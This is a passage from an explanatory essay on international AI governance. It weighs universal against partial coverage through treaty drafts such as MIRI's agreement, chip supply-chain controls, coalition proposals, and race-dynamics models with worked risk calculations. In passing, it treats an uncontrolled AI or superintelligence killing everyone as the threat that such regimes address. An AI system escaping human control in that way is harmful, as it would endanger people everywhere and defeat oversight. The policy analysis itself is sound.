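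On that premise, the level of coverage that was tolerable for nuclear weapons is too low for AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. The world has survived those four exceptions, but the draft's commentary compares even one superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, also concludes that a threat to people everywhere requires an agreement that covers the whole world.

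Such an agreement might have to cover more developers each year. The *Summary* of the draft agreement from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that better algorithms and hardware steadily make it easier to train a potentially lethal AI. As algorithms improve, a developer that is too small to train one today could become able to do so with the chips it already has.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* that a government would join a ban if it understood the threat, because its leaders do not want to die either. They say that people who expect defection are imagining a different gamble, with a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to take that bet, or might believe that those are the odds. They would enforce the ban against such a state, with military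 force as a last resort.

This is consistent with Hirshleifer's finding that free riding is less tempting in weakest-link problems, but it makes cooperation depend on what governments believe about the danger. The least worried government is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate may be far from the authors'. The premise of near-certain disaster is also contested. If the odds were closer to 5% than to 100%, one outsider would still be dangerous, but everyone else's caution would matter much more.

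A milder version of the argument has already changed what Anthropic, a leading developer, promises. The company used to commit to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. The policy argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

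Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, and the company has a commercial interest in concluding that it should not pause alone. Still, the change is direct evidence that incomplete coverage can weaken the promises of careful developers, apart from anything that developers outside the rules do. The policy calls for outside bodies to govern "all relevant frontier AI developers" while sparing smaller ones unnecessary work.

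### Critics of a coalition of democracies

The same disagreement divides people who want binding rules between countries. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for governments to be able to block dangerous models after independent testing. It also proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate safety rules, share chips and chip-making equipment, and deny both to adversaries. The coalition would try to draw in other countries by increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion.

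In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) replies that the risks Amodei describes extend beyond the coalition. A biological weapon designed with a frontier model, or an AI system out of control, would threaten people in member and non-member countries alike. Ryan concludes that global risks need governance with global reach.

Worldwide harm does not by itself mean that coverage must be nearly universal. A catastrophe could kill people in every country even if only two countries had developers able to cause it, and rules binding developers in those two countries would then be enough. Blomquist and colleagues write that most of the risks may originate in a handful of countries, although the consequences affect everyone.

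Ryan's point about verification is harder to answer. Inspectors must be able to look where the risks are, "not only where political trust already resides". A coalition of democracies would leave out China, which has several frontier developers, so by the weakest-link argument it would miss some of the developers that matter most. Ryan notes that the nuclear safeguards system, despite its faults, was meant for rivals as well as friends.

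Ryan also raises a serious objection to the essay's own position. Negotiators spent a decade on a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft text. Ryan takes this as a reason to start work on verification early, but it could equally mean that rivals may never accept inspections intrusive enough to be useful.

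The essay's other argument is about legitimacy. Many developing countries have weak cyber defences and health systems with little spare capacity, yet Amodei mentions them only as recipients of benefits. Ryan doubts that they will cooperate with rules they didn't help write, and wants the most exposed states to help set standards for testing and reporting through a United Nations process. Few of these countries have a frontier developer to regulate now, but their cooperation would matter more if developers began looking to build data centres beyond the coalition's reach.

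Other critics oppose the division into blocs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects to export controls and to rules set by exclusive "small cliques", while The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a return to Cold War logic. These objections would apply even to a coalition that made everyone safer, so they add little to the weakest-link argument.

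### A calculation with twenty developers

A simple example shows how much a few developers outside the licensing regime matter. Suppose twenty developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Now suppose a licence cuts a developer's yearly chance to 0.2%. If three developers remain outside the regime, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 − (0.998¹⁷ × 0.98³), or 9.0%.

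| Developers outside the regime | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 19.9% |
| 20 (no regime) | 33.2% |

The three outsiders account for most of the 9.0% risk, with a combined chance of 5.9% against 3.3% for the seventeen licensed developers. But by covering 85% of developers, the regime still achieves 83% of the risk reduction that universal coverage would bring. Small independent risks add up almost like contributions to Hirshleifer's total-effort good, so one missing developer doesn't ruin the result.

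Even if regulators made the seventeen licensed developers perfectly safe, the three outsiders would keep the total risk at 5.9%. Licensing those three at the existing standard instead would lower it to 3.9%. Past a certain point, a regime reduces risk more by licensing the last few developers than by tightening the rules for those it already covers.

But partial coverage achieves almost nothing if one developer outside the regime is very dangerous. If one of the twenty has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe that year and the others have a 2% chance each, the total risk without any regime is 93.2%. Licensing the other nineteen lowers it only to 90.4%. This is the world that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

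The example assumes that the twenty risks are independent. But developers use similar methods and may share blind spots, which would make the total risk smaller and the weakest-link argument much stronger. Suppose that in 2% of years those methods contain a hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe at any unlicensed developer, and that the licence's safeguards catch the flaw nine times in ten. The total risk without a regime is 2%. Universal licensing lowers it to 0.2%, but if even one developer stays outside, it is 2% again.

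Multiplying the same yearly chances over a decade could also exaggerate the danger, because developers react to events. *Safety Cases* (2024), which deals with the different parts of one developer's AI system, notes that a developer would probably respond to a failed attempt at catastrophe by guarding against the next, for example by withdrawing all its systems until it has justified their safety again. A near miss at one developer might likewise make the others more careful.

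The risk from each outsider may not stay at 2% either, because outsiders may respond to the rules. *Racing to the precipice* models an AI race in which additional teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger. However, the regime with three outsiders would still do some good unless each outsider's yearly risk rose nearly sixfold, to about 11.6%.

### The risk of getting no one

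The practical objection to requiring universal coverage is that it may result in no coverage at all. If an agreement takes effect only when every country with a frontier developer has joined, each of those countries can veto it, and the last to join can demand whatever concessions it wants. A national law that takes effect only after foreign rivals pass the same law might be delayed indefinitely.

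In the twenty-developer example, suppose governments can either have a regime with three ordinary outsiders for certain, or hold out for universal coverage and get nothing if they fail. Holding out gives the lower expected risk only if its chance of success is above about 83%. If the regime would instead leave out only the developer with a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, holding out is better if its chance of success is above about 3%. How long governments should insist on universal coverage therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they think the worst outsider is.

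The choice may not be so stark, since a partial regime can grow. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join his coalition, but thinks it is worth building even if that never happens. Blomquist and colleagues observe that rules on nuclear safety, aviation and food were local or national before they became international, and suggest a similar path for AI. Even MIRI, which believes a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger every state, has drafted an agreement that begins with the United States and China and adds other countries later.

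Whether membership grows, though, depends partly on who the founders are. MIRI's draft starts with the two countries that have the most capable developers, so those two signatures alone would cover most of the leading capability. Amodei's coalition would start with countries that already trust one another and would try to hold back the rest by denying them chips. Ryan's criticism applies most strongly to this second approach, because the countries with the most dangerous developers outside the coalition would also have the least reason to trust its inspectors.

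## The case that covering the leaders and the chips is enough

A regime that covers only some countries and companies might still contain the danger if outsiders could not build a frontier model without something its members control. Supporters of this view would bind the few developers that set the frontier and keep advanced chips away from anyone who refuses the rules. In the example with twenty developers, the three outsiders would still be unlicensed, but they would lack computers powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

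Someone can support partial coverage without thinking the danger is small. MIRI, whose researchers believe that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, has written a detailed plan for an international agreement on AI development. MIRI wants every country to join eventually, but designed the agreement to work while some stay out.

### Four bottlenecks in the chip industry

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's full draft agreement and a commentary. The commentary and a MIRI Technical Governance Team post about countries that stay outside the agreement describe four steps in chip production, each dominated by one or a few companies.

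| Step | What it supplies | Who dominated it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Plans for AI chips | Nvidia (United States), with the vast majority |
| Fabrication | The chips' main processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of the market |
| Lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

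The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the market for nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The controls could also be narrow. By Belfield's figures, the best AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls need not cover ordinary phones and laptops.

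A country cannot easily escape controls by stockpiling chips, because chips wear out and newer ones soon outperform them. The Netherlands can hold up the production of advanced chips anywhere, even if it has few in its own data centres, but a country with large data centres could keep training with the chips it already has. The MIRI team therefore considers it vital that the countries already holding very large numbers of chips join.

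All this assumes that officials can tell where chips go and who uses them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current American export controls do not by themselves make this possible.

### MIRI's limits on training, chips and research

The agreement's first members, the United States and China, would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto, and a technical body under the council would do the daily work.

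The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the level at which the EU requires notification and a hundredth of California's threshold. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than this. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation.

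The draft requires a strict licence for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. It could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, had approved the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Any further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, but a large modification would still take many chips.

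To make these limits enforceable, the draft requires anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, to house their chips in declared and monitored facilities. Governments would have 120 days to find and register such clusters. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could mostly stay where they are.

The figure of 16 is based on how long a training run would take. At optimistic but realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do a run that required approval, but would struggle to finish one that the agreement bans. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in 12 days, so the agreement depends on inspectors finding clusters a hundredth the size of the largest data centres, which have more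 than 100,000 chips.

Better algorithms would slowly undo these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a run of about 4 × 10²² FLOP could match one that takes 10²⁴ today, and 16 chips could finish it in about four weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips, but it does not restrict applications such as medical diagnosis.

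Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence just by being run. Much stronger models exist now. If people can use them for AI research, inspectors would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, and the commentary expects that to be harder.

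### What the agreement does about countries that stay out

Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but they would normally refuse to sell to a non-member. The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment. Even a sale between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave. A factory can go on producing for much longer than the few years a chip is useful.

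Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use. The commentary suggests members could cut off this access too if necessary.

People and companies from member countries could not conduct, fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or supply tools for it, anywhere. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want this rule to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They also want researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move abroad to continue banned work, and they propose paid positions in safer research for those who stay. A few departures could matter a great deal, since probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

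Countries would also have reasons to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications. Poorer members would get technical help, and richer ones would pay a share of their monitoring costs. Countries that refused to join would face import bans on their AI services, which would help to equalise the burden on rivals.

If a government or company still headed towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force. A government that took such action would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the action to annex territory or change a regime.

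The MIRI team acknowledges that without worldwide coverage, a pause "cannot fully eliminate the risk". Members would also have to pay to monitor outsiders, and a member could secretly move its own research to one of them. The team still calls partial adoption "not a deal-breaker", because with few chips outside the coalition, forbidden projects would progress more slowly and members would have longer to find and stop them.

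Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. But they think the world may need decades to make superintelligence safe. The measures against outsiders would have to provide nearly all the additional time.

### Terms for leaving

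Under MIRI's draft, a country can withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other countries may still use force against it if it tries to build a superintelligence.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members have to wait only four months before leaving an agreement. Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China, with some weaker countries outside. One of them obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build a data centre. Since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, a member that had to wait a year before leaving could be overtaken.

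A non-member's progress in AI could give members legal grounds to leave the treaty without using its withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a country to withdraw, under narrow conditions, after a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely case would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

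These notice periods reflect different expectations about chip controls. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up. In that case, a government might hesitate to sign an agreement that held it back for a year while a rival caught up. If members could prevent or predict a build-up, as MIRI intends, they would have less need to leave quickly, and the longer notice period would give the remaining members time to dismantle a departing member's clusters.

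### Chips and trade for countries that regulate

Belfield proposes using the same bottlenecks without halting frontier development. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries whose frontier AI rules met an international standard. An International AI Agency would set the standard and monitor compliance. Belfield models this on the nuclear system, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards.

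The agreement would need only a few countries at first. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together control the supply chain, and Belfield expects them to share an interest in preventing any country from becoming a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

Members could build the system in steps. A registry of chips could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members would then record who is responsible for each chip as it changes hands, and require chips to have security features, such as a way to check their location. Finally, they would refuse sales to countries without certification. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

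Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would also apply pressure through finished products. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, much as existing bodies oversee national rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. Members could ban imports of any goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and stop selling chips to that country. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short account of the same plan, a country could face these restrictions if its rules were too lax or it failed to enforce them.

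National regulators would deal directly with the companies, which would make it easier to protect developers' secrets from foreign inspectors. Countries without the expertise to monitor companies could ask the international body to do it for them.

Trager and colleagues also have an answer to the familiar problem that each country would prefer the others to bear the cost of sanctions. After a transition period, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law to be certified. A member that kept trading with outsiders would then risk losing its certification and facing the bans itself. Whether such threats hold a coalition together depends on how much trade its members control. The plan covers only civilian AI, however, so a military project could remain outside it even in a certified country.

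The leading AI countries might not accept checks built into their own chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls this the most immediate objection to such schemes. It replies that chip makers would prefer one international standard to several national ones, and that governments already restricting exports would gain a more precise tool than an embargo.

Amodei's coalition would also use access to chips as leverage, but its founders would be democracies, whereas Belfield and Trager would admit countries based on how well they regulate AI. Under Belfield's plan, China could in principle earn access to chips by accepting safeguards and proving that it followed them. Belfield still thinks the international agency would more likely start without China, given its rivalry with the United States, its anger over export controls and American fears of espionage.

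### Regulating a few large companies

Within one country, the equivalent proposal is to regulate only the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a law covering any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

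Their main argument is that spending is a steadier guide than training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that uses extra computation to work through a question before answering, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It is also becoming harder to say what counts as training, such as whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data or to run an experiment that failed. A regulator would need precise rules, which developers could exploit to stay just below the threshold.

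A law that regulates companies can also address dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems, or combine several small models into a system more dangerous than any of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the law should be, from simple disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear power plants receive.

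A company could try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, in banking for example, and this would be easy to spot in an industry with so few firms. Belfield suggests that governments could also prevent a company that refuses to comply from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that their law would cover too few developers. If models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, rules for the largest companies might not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, and with constant chip prices, an ability that cost $1 billion in computation to produce would cost about $37 million three years later, well within reach of companies the law did not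 cover.

They admit they "do not have any very good answer" for that world. They consider strict controls on who can use and possess powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such controls would work without close cooperation between countries. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They would also keep the rules for large companies, because those companies' models would still pose the newest risks.

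A narrow law could instead list in advance the events that would widen its coverage, such as a smaller developer's model passing a test for a dangerous ability, an open-weight model reaching a certain level, or someone using an uncovered model to cause serious harm. MIRI's draft allows the head of the technical body to change the compute limits immediately when delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

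Such triggers have to work early. One that depends on harm comes too late for the first victims, and one that depends on the release of an open-weight model comes after people have downloaded it. To act sooner, a regulator would need to know when a smaller developer's training runs were approaching the frontier. Broader registration would provide that information, so narrow licensing would work better with it.

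### Could the plan work without China?

Controlling chips is much less effective if China is outside the coalition. China has frontier developers, large data centres and its own chip industry. Belfield judged in 2024 that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. In late 2025 the MIRI team wrote that China was trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain but making slow progress, while Scher and colleagues noted that it already produced some notable AI chips.

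Belfield concedes that withholding chips encourages the target to build its own supply chain and find algorithms that need fewer chips. The leverage is therefore likely to shrink as members use it. This is less of a problem with a small country that could never build a chip industry, but China is the outsider that matters most. Belfield replies that an agreement offering China a way to regain advanced chips would be an improvement, because the United States already denies China those chips and will probably continue to.

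Bringing China in, as MIRI proposes, would solve this problem but require large concessions from both sides. The United States would give up its lead in AI. China would accept limits on research into better chips and an American veto over its purchases of chip-making equipment while its chip industry was still behind. Both would have to accommodate Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI processors and which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does under the nuclear treaty.

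The two governments might also find it hard to trust the inspections. Under the draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. Since the United States and China would be its only initial members, either could block an inspection in its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which both would be expected to use anyway under the draft.

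The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals do make such concessions when they face a common enemy. Athens and Sparta united against Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The essay's main example is the alliance between Britain and the Soviet Union, which Winston Churchill embraced despite his long opposition to communism.

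The essay acknowledges that superintelligence is a less obvious threat than an invading army. This weakens the comparison considerably, because Churchill made his offer after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, waiting for equally clear proof would take too long, so governments would have to form the alliance based on a prediction that many experts dispute.

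### The risk of war

Threats of force might deter most outsiders but, according to the same essay, probably not all. It argues that some powerful governments or companies are likely to believe so strongly in the rewards of superintelligence that no threat would stop them. The coalition should therefore expect to carry out some of its threats.

Scher and colleagues cite two precedents: the United States and Israel reportedly used a computer virus to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an attack on data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent. Sanctions have a mixed record too, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite them.

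To limit escalation, the draft has members agree not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression. A country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. It might not believe its project was dangerous, and it might suspect the attackers of protecting their own lead. The Executive Council would review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

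The MIRI team describes another way enforcement could fail. If members discovered a secret project and were not certain they could stop it, those with enough chips of their own might abandon the agreement and join the race.

Belfield and Trager avoid much of this danger by relying on trade, but their plans would put little pressure on a country that could make its own chips and did not need to sell AI products to the members.

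## The case that partial coverage makes matters worse

Supporters of nearly universal coverage and those who would settle for covering the leading developers and the chips mostly agree that a regime with gaps does some good. Other critics think such a regime can do harm, because it slows the developers that comply and rewards those that don't.

This argument became prominent in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Opponents replied that any realistic pause would leave some countries out. They predicted that laboratories in the paused countries would secretly rent computers abroad, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign laboratories, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment and take the lead. As they caught up, voters and companies in the paused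 countries would demand an end to the pause, which would probably come abruptly.

These critics worried about a pause ending abruptly because chips would have kept improving during it. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten years. When a ten-year pause ended, developers could use all of that increase at once, and safety researchers, who had been studying only older models, would have little time to adapt.

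No government has imposed such a pause, so nobody has tested these predictions directly. Chinese developers have since built frontier models without any Western pause, so an outsider's progress is not in itself evidence that rules caused it. Governments have also turned their attention to chips, which the pause proposals of 2023 largely ignored. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research on better AI chips as well as training.

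The same reasoning applies less strongly to a licence that delays a release by a month, and how much less depends on how developers and their customers respond.

### Four responses to a rule that binds only some

Customers can respond fastest. If a covered developer's product arrives late, costs more or refuses more requests, they can buy from an outsider.

Companies and researchers can also leave, although moving a laboratory is much harder than changing a supplier. These first two responses are forms of leakage, the movement of development, talent or customers to outsiders because of the rules.

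A covered company can instead stay and lobby for weaker rules, citing its uncovered rivals as its main argument. Or it can follow the letter of the law and cut every precaution the law does not require. Neither response would show up in a count of covered developers or their computing power.

Each response calls for a different remedy. The EU's rules apply to everyone who sells in Europe, so a foreign rival cannot avoid them and keep its European customers. That protects covered developers from losing sales there, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing the research elsewhere. A ban on citizens working for unlicensed foreign laboratories, as MIRI proposes, would stop those citizens from taking their research abroad to such laboratories, but it wouldn't protect covered developers from losing sales.

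Evidence of relocation is thin. The nearest case in recent years is Meta's decision to withhold some of its Llama models from Europe, but the company kept selling other products there. Evidence of lobbying is easier to find but hard to interpret. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the August 2026 framework and submitted edits. Outsiders don't know whether those edits weakened, strengthened or only clarified the framework.

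### The open-weight exemption

That framework can test whether partial coverage causes leakage, because it asks for up to 30 days' access to leading closed American models and exempts open-weight ones. If it does, customers should be moving to exempt models, and developers should be tempted to publish their weights to escape the review. Publication would be the worse outcome, because nobody can recall a published model.

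Five Democratic senators raised the first possibility in a letter on 4 August, the day officials presented the framework to companies. They wrote that inconsistent policy, such as the June interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI, would push customers towards foreign models, including Chinese ones. They argued that customers who had seen an American model disappear overnight would delay using American models, keep them out of critical work or adopt foreign ones as a hedge.

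Some customers have adopted Chinese models. DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese open-weight models, which are far cheaper, for routine analysis. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees named DoorDash, Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

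But the rules may have had little to do with it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that the main reasons were the prices American companies charge and the ease of adapting a downloaded model. The House chairs likewise reported that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Bresnick thinks unpredictable policy makes the problem worse, which is plausible, because a customer can keep running a downloaded model whatever a government does. But customers face a similar risk from China, where Bresnick sees signs that officials are debating whether to deny foreigners their most advanced models.

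The evidence on developers is even weaker. Amazon published the weights of Ergo in December, but Ergo trails the best closed models, so the review might not have applied to it. Some small open-weight developers fear the opposite of leakage, that customers will prefer closed models because those models look government-approved.

To separate the effect of the rules from that of price, someone would have to compare similarly priced covered and exempt models before and after June and August. Until then, the exemption shows that customers will move for a cheaper product, but not that a 30-day review makes them move.

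### A race between teams

Because there is so little direct evidence, much of the argument rests on mathematical models. Most of them derive from *Racing to the precipice*, written in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In this model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in precautions do.

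A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's building a safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its hostility toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, even their own. By taking slightly fewer precautions, a team gains a slightly better chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full precautions if that figure exceeds 1. More teams or more hostility therefore mean fewer precautions. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

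| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk in every column is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. This is a problem for registration, which is meant to reassure developers about their rivals. However, the information in the model is about capability, which a registry would not reveal if it told developers only whether their rivals had done their safety tests.

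The paper does not model a regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose there are five teams with μ = 1, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capability, and a licence forces some of them to take full precautions. The others know this and respond as they like.

| Teams licensed, out of five | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 5 | 0% |

Partial coverage helps at every step here, and the last two licences help the most. The unlicensed teams win more often, but they also become more careful, because the licensed teams can no longer undercut them on precautions. With four teams licensed, the remaining one raises its precautions from 0.2 to about 0.6, because it needs to skip only enough to beat rivals that cannot skip any.

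Partial coverage can lose its benefit if the rules create new outsiders. With two unlicensed teams, the chance of disaster is 50%, and licensing one lowers it to about 12%. If a third team then enters outside the regime, perhaps because investors see an opening, the chance returns to 50%. The critics' case therefore depends heavily on developers entering or relocating outside the regime, since an outsider's ability to go faster is not enough to support it.

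These results assume that licensed teams take full precautions and never succeed in weakening the rules. They also assume a single race with a single winner.

### Companies that race at a loss

A 2025 model by Tan, described in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), helps explain why a company might race even if it believes the danger is real. In the model, two companies decide when to launch a product that may cause great damage. The damage hits both companies equally, whichever launches first, so a company choosing between launching first and launching second ignores it.

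Suppose launching costs $1 billion, a disaster would cost each company $10 billion, the launch has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets a fifth of the market. Launching first is better than launching second if the market is worth more than about $2.1 billion. But the first company expects to make money only if the market is worth more than about $4.7 billion. Between those two values, both companies would race to launch a product that each expects to lose money on.

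Making the first company pay for the damage it causes would make it launch later. But if the law could reach only that company, the other would still launch early and take the lead. The outcome would then depend on which company was more careful.

### Developers that copy whoever is winning

A group led by The Anh Han of Teesside University has used evolutionary game theory to build a series of models. Developers in these models tend to copy whoever is earning more instead of calculating the best move.

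*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the basic version. Safe developers pay a small cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a disaster and lose everything. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, which is split if both finish together.

When the race is short and the prize is large, the small sums earned along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour still spreads unless *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

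That leaves three zones. Above 78%, developers act safely without regulation. Below 33%, developers as a group earn more by taking the risk, so forcing them to be safe makes them worse off. Regulation helps only between those two thresholds, where developers left alone come to behave unsafely and all end up poorer.

Han and colleagues found that the middle zone grows as more teams join, since a larger group is more likely to contain one that cuts corners and wins. They also tried a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. This tit-for-tat strategy often sustains cooperation in other games, but it made little difference in a short race. In a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, safe behaviour became the norm, and the regulator's problem was sometimes too much caution.

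Governments should be careful with the claim that safety rules can make everyone worse off, because "everyone" in these models means the developers. Han's group also tried sharing the losses among all the racers, but its calculations leave out the public. A 30% chance of a disaster might be worth taking for a company that would lose only its investment, but unacceptable to the people living nearby.

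### Punishing everyone, or only those who promised

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents a later model in which safe developers can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, though this also slows the punisher. They might report misconduct to the authorities, for example, or refuse to share research. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both sides, safe behaviour prevails throughout the middle zone. But punishment that slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where it would have been beneficial. Rewards that help safe developers move faster do not have this drawback.

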